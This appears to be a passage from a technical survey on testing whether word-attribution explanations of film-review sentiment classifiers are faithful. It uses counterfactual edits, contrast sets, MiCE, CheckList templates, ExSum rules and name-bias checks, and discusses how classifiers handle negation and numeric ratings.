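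Part of an edit's effect can also appear in the Shapley value of a word that nobody edited. Deleting "not" from "not dreadful" lowers the logit by three points, from 1 to −2. The loss of "not", which had a Shapley value of 1, accounts for one point. The other two come from "dreadful", whose value drops from 0 to −2 when it stands alone.

If an edit reverses the true label but the prediction stays the same, the classifier is wrong about one of the two reviews, so the pair is mainly evidence about the classifier. Either it responds weakly to the edited words, or the rest of the review outweighs them. An explanation that ranks those words highly can still be correct, since the logit may have fallen from 5 to 1 without crossing zero. But if the logit hardly moved, it is hard to believe an explanation that gives "great" a large positive score in one version and "awful" a large negative score in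 the other.

Evaluators should separately report the pairs in which the classifier's prediction doesn't flip, instead of discarding them. In the pairs that flip, the classifier responded to the words the editor considered important, so an explanation that highlights obvious sentiment words will look better on those pairs than on all pairs.

### Reviews revised by people

The best-known counterfactual pairs come from Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They sampled 2,500 IMDB reviews, leaving out the longest fifth, and paid crowd workers to reverse each one's sentiment while keeping it coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Two workers revised each review, which took about five minutes. The team read every revision, rejected about 2% and kept one per review, leaving 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for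 validation and 488 for testing.

They then trained several classifiers and tested each on the original reviews and on the revised ones. These are the accuracies in percent, with the original reviews first in each cell:

| Classifier | Trained on 1,707 originals | Trained on 19,000 originals | Trained on 1,707 originals and their revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 80.0 → 51.0 | 87.8 → 60.9 | 83.7 → 87.3 |
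| Naive Bayes | 74.9 → 47.3 | 84.3 → 42.8 | 86.1 → 91.2 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 79.3 → 55.7 | 86.3 → 68.0 | 81.5 → 92.0 |
| BERT | 87.4 → 82.2 | 93.2 → 88.3 | 88.5 → 95.1 |

The first two classifiers use weighted word counts and ignore word order. With the smaller training set, both fell to about chance on the revised reviews. The LSTM lost 24 points and BERT only 5. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT benefited from its earlier training on much more text.

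A fall in accuracy also sets a minimum for how often the prediction failed to flip, because a classifier that is right about the original and wrong about the revision has given both the same label. The LSTM trained on the smaller set must therefore have kept its prediction in at least 24% of the pairs, and the support vector machine in at least 29%.

Some of these failures come from words that the revisers had little reason to change. The word-count classifiers had learned to associate "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones. When a reviser turned a negative review of a horror film into a positive one, "horror" stayed in the text and still shifted the prediction towards "negative". A faithful explanation of such a classifier should give "horror" a high score, but a test that accepts only edited words as correct would count that score as an error.

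The revisions may also be unusual in ways unrelated to sentiment. A BERT model could tell revised reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, so some of the fall may come from unfamiliar phrasing. *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (2019) sets up experiments to test whether the gains from training on the pairs come from having both versions of a review or from language that occurs only in the revisions.

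People also disagree about what to change. Kaushik and colleagues compared two workers' revisions of each review by dividing the number of positions both edited by the number either edited. The average was 25.5%, ranging from 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens to 16.2% for those of more than 300. One worker's edits are therefore a sample of the words whose editing could have reversed the review's sentiment, so low precision is weak evidence against an explanation. This should be less of a problem for short treebank sentences.

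Comparing edited words with random ones is also too easy a test. When workers made negative reviews positive, the words they removed most often included "bad", "worst" and "waste", and the words they added most often included "great", "good" and "best". A list of sentiment words would beat random selection on these pairs without using the classifier. The evaluator can make the test harder by adding such a list as a second baseline, or by comparing the edited words with sentiment words in the same review that the workers left unchanged.

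### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) rewrote the same 488 test reviews themselves for *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They argue that experts understand better than crowd workers what a dataset is meant to test. They also avoided looking at a model's predictions while editing, so that they would not tailor the pairs of original and edited reviews to one model's weaknesses. The pairs are useful for comparing explanation methods because no attribution influenced the choice of words.

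A BERT classifier scored 93.8% on the original reviews and 84.2% on the experts' rewrites. With the same setup and training data, it scored 88.3% on the crowd workers' revisions, so the expert edits seem harder for the model. Researchers who had not written the expert edits labeled them almost as accurately as the originals, scoring 94.3% on a sample of originals and 93.9% on the matching rewrites.

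Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of pairs in which the classifier gets both versions right, which was 77.8% for BERT. Given the two accuracies, BERT got both versions wrong in almost no pairs, so its prediction must have stayed the same in roughly 22% of pairs.

"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" stresses that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". Failure on an edited review shows that the classifier is wrong near the original, but success on a few edits doesn't show that it would handle others. Tests of explanations have the same weakness, because an attribution that ranks the edited words correctly may still misrank words that no editor changed.

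Many of the edits change several things at once. One editor made five changes to turn a negative review positive. Among them, the gags went from "copious" to "hilarious", the film went from one that "fails miserably" to connect with its audience to one that "creates a deep connection", and "promising" became "perfect". If the prediction flips, any of the five changes may have caused it, alone or in combination. "Promising" was already positive, so an explanation that scores it as evidence for "positive" in the negative review is probably right, even though the edit replaced it.

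An evaluator can separate the effects of the changes in a counterfactual edit by undoing them in every combination. Five changes give 32 versions of the review, which a classifier can process in seconds. The smallest set of changes that still flips the prediction is a better standard for judging an explanation than the full edit. Some versions will read oddly, however, because they may praise the film in one half and condemn it in the other.

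### Edits by a language model

Human editors try to change the true label, which may not change the classifier's prediction. A program can instead search for an edit that changes the prediction of one particular classifier. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) first train a language model, the editor, to fill gaps in reviews given a target label. They then mask the words with the largest gradient norms, give the editor the opposite label and let it propose 15 ways to fill the gaps. A binary search looks for the smallest share of masked words, up to 55%, that flips the prediction. If no proposal flips it, the search continues from the most promising ones for up to three rounds.

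MiCE flipped the predictions of a RoBERTa classifier with 95.9% accuracy on IMDB for all 5,000 test reviews. The average edit changed 17.3% of the words. With an editor trained on randomly chosen gaps instead of those with large gradients, the average edit changed 25.7%. The edited text was about as predictable to a language model as the original, which suggests it was fluent. Each edit took around 15 seconds.

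MiCE's edits rarely match the ones a person would make. On 76 reviews where the experts' contrast edits had also flipped the classifier's prediction, the experts changed 14.9% of the words and MiCE changed 17.9%, but MiCE changed only 29.8% of the words that the experts had changed. Since both edits reversed the prediction, there is often more than one correct set of words to change.

MiCE edits are also unsuitable for comparing the gradient norm with other attribution methods. MiCE uses the gradient norm to choose where to edit, so the gradient norm will rank the edited words high. Ross and colleagues offer the edits as explanations themselves, and that use doesn't have this problem.

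The closest ready-made source of counterfactual edits for the treebank is Polyjuice, a 2021 editing program. Ross and colleagues describe it as general-purpose and untargeted, meaning it doesn't aim for a particular label. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) uses a set of SST-2 test sentences that Polyjuice edited and people then labelled, so the evaluator knows which edits reversed the sentiment. According to *CORE* (2022), generators of this kind struggle with IMDB reviews, which average 233 words.

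### Ratings that override the text

The rating shortcut known from earlier IMDB classifiers also appeared in MiCE's edits. One IMDB review praises a film's "outstanding acting abilities" and "comic moments" and ends with "7/10". MiCE changed only the rating, to "4/10", and the RoBERTa classifier switched from positive to negative, so the new rating must have caused the switch. Any explanation of the original prediction that does not rank the rating near the top has missed something important.

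Ross and colleagues then looked for a wider pattern in 902 edits that had each changed no more than 5% of a review. For each word, they compared how often MiCE removed or inserted it with how often it occurred in the reviews. Ratings were prominent in both directions:

| Change in prediction | Words removed unusually often | Words inserted unusually often |
|---|---|---|
| Positive to negative | 10/10, 8/10, 7/10, 9, enjoyable | awful, disappointed, 1, 4, annoying |
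| Negative to positive | 4/10, ridiculous, horrible, 4, predictable | excellent, enjoy, amazing, entertaining, 10 |

They conclude that the classifier may ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating. The counts support this, but they don't show how many of the 902 flips resulted from changing the rating alone. The editor had also learned from IMDB reviews that low ratings go with negative labels, so it would tend to change ratings even if they had little effect on the classifier's predictions.

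A human revision that makes several changes also leaves it unclear which one flipped the prediction. For example, one crowd worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". The evaluator needs two more versions, one with only the adjective changed and one with only the rating changed. If changing only the rating flips the prediction and changing only the adjective does not, an explanation should rank the rating first.

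A positive review that ends with "4/10" has no obvious true label, so it is a poor test of accuracy, but it can still show whether an explanation matches what the classifier does. An attribution method that works well on treebank sentences may never have been tested on a classifier that uses numeric ratings as a shortcut.

### Counting how much an editor has to change

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, use an editor to compare attribution methods. They mask the 10% of tokens that a method ranks highest and have the editor fill the gaps so that the text fits the opposite label. If the classifier's prediction doesn't flip, they mask the top 20%, then 30%, and stop at 50%. They consider a method more faithful if the editor needs to replace fewer tokens to flip the prediction.

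The classifiers are two versions of Gemma, a decoder language model with about 2 billion parameters. One version is fine-tuned on each dataset, and the other is a general chat version that follows instructions. Three separate language models served as editors. The table gives the average percentage of tokens masked over 200 examples per dataset, averaged here over the three editors. Lower is better:

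| Method | SST-2, fine-tuned | IMDB, fine-tuned | SST-2, chat version | IMDB, chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient L1 norm | 33.5 | 30.6 | 41.2 | 42.8 |
| Gradient L2 norm | 33.9 | 31.3 | 41.4 | 42.8 |
| Occlusion | 35.2 | 33.3 | 41.1 | 43.2 |
| Gradient × input | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 |
| KernelSHAP | 45.0 | 43.8 | 43.7 | 43.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.7 | 43.5 |
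| Random scores | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.6 | 45.8 |

Reviews that never flip count as 50%, which compresses the scale and makes the differences look smaller than they are. With the fine-tuned model on SST-2, the gradient L1 norm led to a flip in 68% of sentences, occlusion in 54% and random scores in 21%. KernelSHAP and integrated gradients did no better than random. On the chat version, the methods were much closer together, and none beat random scores by more than about four points.

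The gradient norm has an advantage in this test because it measures sensitivity to changing a word, and the editor changes words. Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP instead estimate how much each word contributes to the prediction. A neutral word in a sensitive position contributes nothing, but it gives the editor a good place to insert "awful". The ranking is therefore better evidence of where a change would be effective than of which words led to the prediction. Still, the gradient norm also found planted tokens almost perfectly on BERT, so the test's design may not fully explain its lead here.

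Integrated gradients may have done poorly partly because of its settings. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used a zero baseline and five steps. In the toy example, five steps would give "not" and "dreadful" scores of 1.4 and 0.4 instead of 1 and 0. A zero baseline also worked poorly for finding single planted tokens in BERT. A mask or padding baseline with more steps might do better.

To check that the edited sentences resemble natural text, the pair measured each one's probability under the classifier's own language model. They called a sentence unusual if it was less probable than 99% of 200 original sentences. For the chat version on SST-2, 1% to 11% of the editors' sentences were unusual, depending on the editor and the attribution method. Deleting the tokens instead made 20% to 84% of sentences unusual, and replacing them with unknown tokens made at least 97% unusual. The three editors also produced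 similar rankings of the attribution methods, whereas the rankings from deletion and the various special tokens agreed poorly on this model.

For the fine-tuned model, hardly any sentences were unusual under any kind of replacement, and with mask tokens the share was close to 0%, even though a sentence with up to half of its tokens masked is not natural text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take this as a sign that fine-tuning makes the model less sensitive to such damage. The result also means that the check cannot show whether the edits were natural for this model, on which the attribution methods differed most.

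Improbability measures fluency, and the procedure includes no human check that the new text has the opposite sentiment. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that an editor may flip the prediction by exploiting a shortcut. On IMDB, it could in principle write "2/10" into any suitable gap, and the attribution method would be credited with selecting whichever word was replaced. Results also depend on the editor's skill. On IMDB with the chat version, random scores led to a flip in 30% of reviews with the smallest editor and 55.5% with the largest, so results are comparable only between methods that share an editor.

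### Deleting the only sentiment word

The simplest pairs can be made without an editor. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, searched SST-2 for sentences containing exactly one word from a hand-made list of positive and negative words, then deleted that word. They required exactly one because a second would still carry sentiment after the deletion. For a second set, they took sentences with no listed word and added "it was" followed by a sentiment word.

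Before testing any attributions, Xie and Al-Moubayed checked whether their measure could detect the edits. They used GPT-2 Small and measured the logit for "wonderful" as the next word minus the logit for "awful". Removing a positive word should lower this difference, and removing a negative word should raise it. The difference moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions and 70% of the additions, compared with 50% by chance. They treat this check as a precondition because a measure that misses a deliberately added sentiment word can't support conclusions about explanations.

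The expected direction may have been wrong for some of the remaining 23% of deletions. It depends only on the deleted word, so it can be wrong when that word is negated. The word list predicts that deleting "dreadful" from "not dreadful" will make the text more positive, but the deletion lowers the toy classifier's logit from 1 to −1. A word-level explanation is better tested against the direction in which the output actually moved than against the direction the word list predicts.

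These pairs avoid two problems of the longer edits, because each edit removes only one word and adds none. However, the shortened sentence may be ungrammatical, and removing the only sentiment word usually leaves a neutral sentence instead of one with the opposite sentiment. The evaluator should therefore record the change in the logit and not expect every prediction to flip. The pairs also cover only sentences with one obvious clue, which are probably the easiest to explain correctly.

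### Flipping a prediction and supporting it

The words that would flip a prediction are not always the words that support it most. The toy classifier gives "funny, not dreadful" a logit of 2.5, and the three words have different roles:

| Word | Shapley value | Logit after deleting it | Prediction flips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "funny" | 1.5 | 1 | No |
| "not" | 1 | −0.5 | Yes |
| "dreadful" | 0 | 0.5 | No |

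"Funny" makes the largest average contribution and is enough by itself for a positive prediction, but deleting it does not change the predicted label. Only deleting "not" flips the label. A test based on this edit would penalize a Shapley explanation for ranking "funny" first, even though its scores are correct. Leave-one-out would pass because it gives "not" the highest score.

The result also depends on which edits the evaluator allows. If a substitute for "funny" subtracts 1.5 from the logit, the total falls to −0.5 and the prediction flips. When a sentence contains several compliments and changing any one of them leaves the prediction positive, the smallest edit that flips it has to change more than one.

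Ross and colleagues argue that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and that highlights don't specify the alternative. The alternative is obvious with two classes but not in the five-class treebank, where removing one harsh word may be enough to move a sentence from "very negative" to "negative", while moving it to "positive" may require new praise. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh include the alternative in the attribution by subtracting each word's score for the other label from its score for the predicted one. An evaluator who uses edits on the five-class data should do the same, with the edit's intended label as the alternative.

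## Diagnosing reliance on polarised words, negation and names

When an explanation of a negative prediction ranks "dreadful" first, most readers will accept it, because they would have picked the same word. The classifier may still have made little use of it. An evaluator can find out by editing the word and comparing the effect with its place in the explanation:

| Effect of changing the word | Rank in the explanation | Diagnosis |
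|---|---|---|
| Large | High | The classifier relies on the word, and the explanation is right about it |
| Large | Low | The classifier relies on the word, and the explanation misses it |
| Small | High | The explanation highlights a word that the classifier barely uses |

The diagnosis matters because a classifier that relies too heavily on "dreadful" needs better training data, while a misleading explanation needs a different attribution method or different settings.

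To measure a word's effect, the evaluator deletes it, then tries a neutral replacement such as "long", and compares the change in the logit with the change from editing other words in the sentence. The ranking should use the absolute values of the scores, since a word can also matter by counting against the prediction.

A classifier may rely on a word even if deleting it has little effect. In "a dreadful, awful film", deleting either polarised word may change the output little because the other remains, so the evaluator should also delete both. A low score can also mislead, as in the toy classifier, where "dreadful" has a Shapley value of zero in "not dreadful".

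Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze found a case where LIME highlighted a word that the classifier did not use. Their convolutional network labelled "any grandmother can make a roasted chicken better than this one" positive. Each filter in such a network passes on only the word or phrase that matches it best. No filter selected "can", but LIME still gave it a small score, possibly because "can" becomes the best remaining match in some of LIME's masked versions of the sentence. Few readers would have guessed that the most influential words were "any" and "than".

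### "Not nearly as dreadful as expected"

A fully connected network labelled "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" negative. The network took inputs of up to 25 words and had an accuracy of 0.82. La Malfa and colleagues computed the smallest robust subset of the sentence's words, letting each word outside the subset vary within a box around its eight nearest neighbours. The subset included the polarised words. They conclude that the network failed to combine "not" with "dreadful" and used "not" as evidence for the negative label.

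The subset alone can't establish that, because it has no signs. "Not" may belong to it simply because the box around "not" contains a point that the network treats as strongly positive. Deleting "not" and watching the logit for "positive" would be more informative:

| Logit for "positive" after deleting "not" | Likely cause of the error |
|---|---|
| Rises | The network counts "not" as one more negative word |
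| Hardly moves | The network ignores "not", and "dreadful" decides the prediction |
| Falls | The network responds to the negation, but "dreadful" outweighs it |

If the logit rises, the network is over-sensitive to "not" rather than to "dreadful", and more training examples with "dreadful" may not help.

A convolutional network with an accuracy of 0.89 classified the same sentence correctly. Its architecture may have helped, because a filter that detects a negated phrase works anywhere in the sentence. A fully connected network has separate connections for each position, and "not" can come before "dreadful" in 300 ways across 25 positions. But the convolutional network was also more accurate overall, and one sentence isn't enough to tell whether its architecture made the difference.

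La Malfa and colleagues' other example of over-sensitivity is a tweet, "Morning!! Beautiful isn't it! What you got planned for today?", which another network labelled negative. "Beautiful" is strongly positive, so over-sensitivity to that word would have pushed the prediction towards positive. The "n't" in "isn't" more likely caused the error. Both examples therefore suggest that the networks mishandle negation at least as much as strong adjectives.

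Their appendix contains no count of such errors either. Even with a count, we could infer little about ordinary reviews, because the team deliberately included texts that classifiers tend to get wrong.

Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze's network labelled "Not frightening in the least and very realistic" negative, but its prediction became positive when they removed "not". The network was therefore using "not" as a negative word, as their explanation indicated. The sentence is a slightly awkward test because "not frightening" is a complaint about a horror film, but the network also labelled "Not bad and very comprehensible" negative. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze attribute the errors to the small training set of 2,250 sentences and suggest adding more examples of "not" in similar contexts.

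### Negation and amplification in an LSTM's scores

Arras and colleagues looked for the typical scores of negations and amplifiers (words such as "very") by building hundreds of short phrases. They took the 50 words that their five-class LSTM rated most confidently as positive and the 50 it rated most confidently as negative. They combined these with negations and amplifiers that the LSTM rated neutral by themselves. They then averaged the LRP scores for the predicted class:

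| Type of phrase | Predicted class | Negation | Amplifier | Sentiment word | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated positive | Negative | 2.5 | – | −1.4 | 213 |
| Amplified positive | Very positive | – | 1.1 | 4.5 | 347 |
| Amplified negative | Very negative | – | 0.8 | 4.3 | 173 |
| Negated amplified positive | Negative | 2.74 | −0.34 | −2.00 | 1,745 |

In a negated positive phrase, the positive word still counts against "negative", but the negation outweighs it. An amplifier's score has the same sign as the score of the word it strengthens and is about a fifth to a quarter as large. A reader would hope to see these patterns, which makes the explanations plausible.

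The averages leave out the phrases that the LSTM got wrong. Of the negated positive phrases, it labelled 60% negative, 26% neutral and 14% positive. The team kept only negations for which the LSTM labelled at least 40% of the phrases negative, and then averaged only the phrases labelled negative. The negations kept were "neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor", so the average excludes the most common negation, "not". The team selected amplifiers similarly, since the LSTM had labelled only 29% of the amplified positive phrases very positive and 24% of the amplified negative ones very negative.

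The most revealing result is that the LSTM almost always misclassified negated negative words. It labelled 81% of these phrases negative, 18% very negative and only 1% neutral, which left too few correct cases to average, so the table has no row for them. This shows the "not dreadful" error on a large scale and is much better evidence than two hand-picked sentences. Some of the phrases are odd, though. "Nobody dreadful" is hardly English, and "nor dreadful" would usually be part of a longer sentence. Arras and colleagues suggest that negated negatives are also rarer than negated positives, both in the training data and in language generally.

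### "It never fails to engage us"

The LSTM's error on "it never fails to engage us" involves the same construction, a negation of a negative word. Arras and colleagues shortened the sentence in three ways:

| Text | Sentiment of the prediction |
|---|---|
| "it never fails to engage us" | Negative |
| "engages us" | Positive |
| "never engages us" | Negative |
| "fails to engage us" | Negative |

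The LSTM classifies "engages us" as positive, and either "never" or "fails" is enough to make the classification negative. The explanation showed "never" as a negation in "never engages us", but "fails" seemed to outweigh it in the full sentence.

But a classifier that just added up word scores, with "never" and "fails" both negative, would make the same four predictions, so "never engages us" is weak evidence that the LSTM can handle negation. To tell the two explanations apart, the evaluator would compare the logits of the full sentence with those of "fails to engage us". If "never" makes the output more negative, the LSTM is counting it as a negative word. If the output stays the same, "fails" has overridden "never".

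The LSTM also misclassified "ecks this one off your must-see list" as very positive, apparently because of "must-see". It correctly labelled "neither a must-see film" negative but still labelled "never a must-see film" very positive. "Never" reversed "engages us" but had too little effect on "must-see", so its influence depends on the words around it or on the strength of the word it negates. An evaluator who tests a single negation can't assume that the result holds for others.

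### How common the errors are

Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019), in *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification*, collected sentences that four classifiers all misclassified. The classifiers were BERT, two networks built on LSTMs and a model that ignores word order. They tested them on six datasets, including the five-class treebank, and marked the features of 1,113 shared errors by hand. A sentence could have several features:

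| Feature | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Wrong label in the dataset | 277 |
| No sentiment | 214 |
| Both positive and negative sentiment | 185 |
| Idiom | 132 |
| Negation | 97 |
| Amplifier | 79 |
| Comparison | 68 |
| Sarcasm or irony | 58 |

Negation occurs in only 9% of the shared errors, so these data do not support the view that it causes most mistakes. But the table shows what the sentences contain, not why the classifiers failed, and it has no category for a polarised term that outweighs its context. The shared errors also exclude any negation error that BERT avoided, because all four classifiers had to fail. This probably makes negation look like less of a problem than it is for a small network like the one La Malfa and colleagues used.

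Wrong labels make it harder to debug classifier errors on the treebank. All four classifiers disagreed with the dataset on 452 of the 2,210 test sentences, and Barnes and colleagues judged the dataset's label to be wrong in 91 of them. More than half of the remaining 361 have one of the two extreme labels, so many of these errors may be about how strong the sentiment is rather than whether it is positive or negative. An evaluator should therefore check the label against the sentence before looking for a word the classifier is over-sensitive to.

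Barnes and colleagues also compared correctly and incorrectly classified sentences that contain a negation. The average distance between the negation and the sentiment word was similar, at 2.5 words in the correctly classified sentences and 2.7 in the misclassified ones. The main difference was whether the negation applied to the sentiment word. It did not in 80% of the correctly classified sentences and 25% of the misclassified ones. For example, a classifier can ignore "n't" in "I hadn't heard of the director, but the film is gorgeous" and still be right.

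They take this as a sign that classifiers learn to ignore most negations. The figures would also fit classifiers that handle negation some of the time, since sentences with an irrelevant negation are easier anyway. If a classifier ignores "not", a faithful explanation should give the word a low score, even when it changes the sentence's meaning.

Training on the treebank's labelled phrases may reduce these errors. BERT trained on phrases correctly classified 38.6% of the difficult sentences with negation, compared with 23.9% for BERT trained on whole sentences. On difficult sentences with amplifiers, the figures were 31.9% and 13.9%. This comparison favours the phrase-trained model. The difficult sentences were chosen partly for the sentence-trained model's errors, so it got every treebank sentence among them wrong. Another BERT trained on whole sentences would probably have got some of them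 right. On the full treebank test set, training on phrases raised accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points, from 53.0% to 55.1%.

### Tests built from templates

A collection of real errors contains few examples of any one construction. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, generate examples in bulk with CheckList, a tool that fills templates such as "I didn't love the food" with different negations, verbs and nouns. The tests need only a model's predictions, so they measure what the classifier does without relying on any explanation. These are failure rates for BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on SST-2:

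| Test | Example | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sentiment word | "That cabin crew is extraordinary" | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Negated negative word | "The food is not poor" | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Words between negation and praise | "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great" | 74.0% | 30.2% |
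| Question answered with "no" | "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 55.4% | 54.8% |

BERT almost always recognises a sentiment word but often fails when a negation is far from it. In these failures, an explanation that ranks "awful" first could be entirely faithful, because the classifier relies on "awful" and misses "wasn't". Accuracy on SST-2 is a poor measure of this weakness. The two models scored 92.7% and 94.8%, about two points apart, but their failure rates on negation at the end of a sentence differ by almost 78 points.

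Both models failed at least 95% of tests in which a negated neutral statement, such as "This is not an international flight", should stay neutral. This result is not good evidence about negation, because SST-2 has no neutral class and the models also failed most of the neutral sentences without negation. The team counted a positive probability between one third and two thirds as neutral.

The templates are about airlines, and their failure rates don't indicate how often such sentences occur in film reviews. The rates describe models from 2019 and 2020 and can't be applied to current language models. Ribeiro and colleagues released the tests, so an evaluator can rerun them on the model in question, ideally with film words in the templates.

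### Rules drawn from many explanations

A reader who sees a high score for "memorable" in one review may conclude that the classifier gives high scores to all strongly positive words. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *ExSum*, turn this kind of conclusion into a rule that can be checked. A rule names a group of words and a range in which their scores should fall. It has three measures:

coverage = share of all words to which the rule applies

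validity = share of those words whose scores fall in the range

sharpness = 1 − share of all words' scores that fall in the range

A rule with a very wide range is nearly always valid, but its sharpness is close to zero because almost any word would satisfy it.

The team used SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, to explain a RoBERTa model with 95.6% accuracy, and scaled the scores so that the largest magnitude was 1. "Memorable" scored 0.48 in one review, but only 3.1% of the words that treebank readers had rated more positive than "memorable" scored that high. A rule predicting the scores of these words had to allow anything from −0.01 to 1 to be right about 90% of the time.

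Looking at ten explanations helped less than one might hope. Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of forming rules about positive words and stop words (common words such as "the" and "of") from ten reviews, and only one rule, for stop words, was valid more than 80% of the time. They then spent about three hours building nine rules from 300 sentences, aiming for 90% validity. These are six of them:

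| Words | Range of scores | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negations | −1 to 0.002 | 1.2% | 89.5% | 65.1% |
| Strongly negative adjectives | −1 to −0.06 | 3.2% | 91.6% | 83.5% |
| Other strongly negative words | −1 to −0.01 | 1.2% | 89.9% | 71.4% |
| Strongly positive words | 0.01 to 1 | 5.1% | 91.9% | 40.0% |
| Person names | −0.06 to 0.1 | 2.4% | 90.9% | 28.4% |
| Stop words | −0.07 to 0.12 on average | 47.5% | 90.8% | 23.5% |

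Strongly negative adjectives quite reliably receive negative scores. The rule that strongly positive words score between 0.01 and 1 is much weaker, because about 60% of all words score in that range. Together, the nine rules were valid for 89.4% of the words in 1,910 new sentences, but randomly chosen scores would have satisfied them about 74% of the time.

The wide ranges have at least two possible causes. The model may rely on "gorgeous" heavily in one review and hardly at all in another, or SHAP may miss some of the reliance. The rules summarise scores without testing them, so they can't distinguish between these causes. They can help identify reviews worth editing, such as those where a strongly positive word scores below zero.

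An explanation can highlight words that carry no sentiment, such as stop words. Only 64% of the stop words scored between −0.05 and 0.05, and the ranges lean towards the positive side. According to Zhou and colleagues, this happens because SHAP masks words, and the model's prediction becomes more negative when the missing stop words leave a sentence ungrammatical. SHAP then gives "the" a positive score for keeping the sentence intact.

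Negation words received negative scores almost regardless of which word they modified. Despite these scores, the CheckList results suggest that the classifier does not mistakenly count "not" as a negative word, since a similar RoBERTa model failed only 2.6% of the tests with negated negative words.

A word can have a negative Shapley value even when deleting it would turn a positive prediction negative, because the Shapley value averages over versions with other words missing. Suppose "not" subtracts 3 from the logit by itself, "dreadful" subtracts 1, and the combination adds 5. "Not dreadful" then has a logit of 1, a positive prediction. Deleting "not" would make the prediction negative, yet its Shapley value is −0.5, the average of its effect alone (−3) and its effect when "dreadful" is present (2). A negative score for "not" is therefore a reason to run the deletion test, not evidence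 of an error by itself.

### Names

The team noticed names because several had positive scores in the first explanations they read. Across more sentences, most names had small scores, either positive or negative. That is mildly reassuring about the model as a whole, but nearly one name in ten had a score outside that range.

La Malfa and colleagues call a prediction biased if every robust subset contains a name. To test this, they give each name a higher weight than all the other words combined and find the robust subset with the lowest total weight. If that subset contains a name, no robust subset exists without one.

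An auditor who only needs to know whether a robust subset without names exists can hold every word except the names fixed, let the names vary and run the verifier once. If such a subset exists, it stays robust when all the other non-name words are added, so no permitted change to the names alone can alter the prediction. If none exists, some permitted change to the names alone does alter it.

Two reviews failed the test on a fully connected network with an accuracy of 0.80. The network read only the first ten words of each: "Austin Powers in Goldmember has the right stuff for silly" and "Star/producer Salma Hayek and director Julie Taymor have infused Frida". The second review goes on to call the film "a masterful work of art", but truncation removed that praise and left the network little to use except names and job titles. Its failure may therefore reflect the truncation more than a learned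 prejudice about Salma Hayek.

The boxes for the Hayek review also permitted large changes, covering each word's 375 nearest neighbours, compared with 27 for the Austin Powers review. The embeddings were trained on sentiment, which tends to group words by their association with a class, so the neighbours of "Hayek" need not be names. A box that size may well include ordinary sentiment words, and a prediction that changes when "Hayek" is replaced with "boring" does not show bias in any useful sense.

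A third failure occurred on "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida", with a small ball around each embedding instead of a box. The algorithm returned seven of the ten words, including the forbidden "Derrida". Even in a small ball, the point that flips the prediction may not correspond to any real name.

CheckList has the opposite limitation. It swaps one real name for another and checks whether the prediction changes, which happened in 6.6% of tests for BERT and 2.4% for RoBERTa. Each failure involves a change that could occur in real text, but a pass covers only the names tested. Some failures may be mild, since a move from positive to neutral counts as a change. If the network is small enough, an auditor can run the verifier and then try real names near any counterexample it returns. For BERT and larger models, swapping names is the practical option, and it is most useful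 on reviews that score closest to the classifier's decision boundary.

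## Comparing explanations with human judgements

People who see a word-level explanation usually compare it with the words they would have picked themselves. For film reviews, an evaluator can quantify this comparison by scoring the explanation against either the treebank's own human ratings of words and phrases or rationales that annotators marked in the text. Both comparisons measure plausibility, but the evidence so far suggests that more plausible explanations are often no more faithful than less plausible ones.

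### Treebank labels as the reference

Every word in the treebank has a sentiment label, which readers gave it out of context. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding*, treated the distance between a word's label and neutral as its correct importance. "Dreadful" and "gorgeous" are both important by this standard, and "the" is not. The team then measured the Pearson correlation (1 is a perfect linear match, 0 is no linear relation) between these distances and each method's scores. The classifier was a DistilBERT model fine-tuned on SST-2:

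| Method | 1,821 positive and negative test sentences | All 2,210 test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| LAFA (the team's own method) | 0.494 | 0.481 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.484 | 0.471 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.468 | 0.454 |
| Gradient × input | 0.456 | 0.448 |
| Squared gradient norm | 0.441 | 0.430 |
| SHAP, zero baseline | 0.400 | 0.392 |
| SHAP, similar reviews as baseline | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| Random scores | 0.039 | 0.040 |

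SmoothGrad averages the gradients from several copies of the sentence with random noise added. LAFA starts from SmoothGrad's scores and raises a word's score if similar words had large gradients in similar reviews. LAFA beats SmoothGrad by only 0.01, and the team chose some of LAFA's settings using the first 100 test sentences. The test also ignores whether a score is positive or negative, because the reference scores have no signs and the team squared the methods' values.

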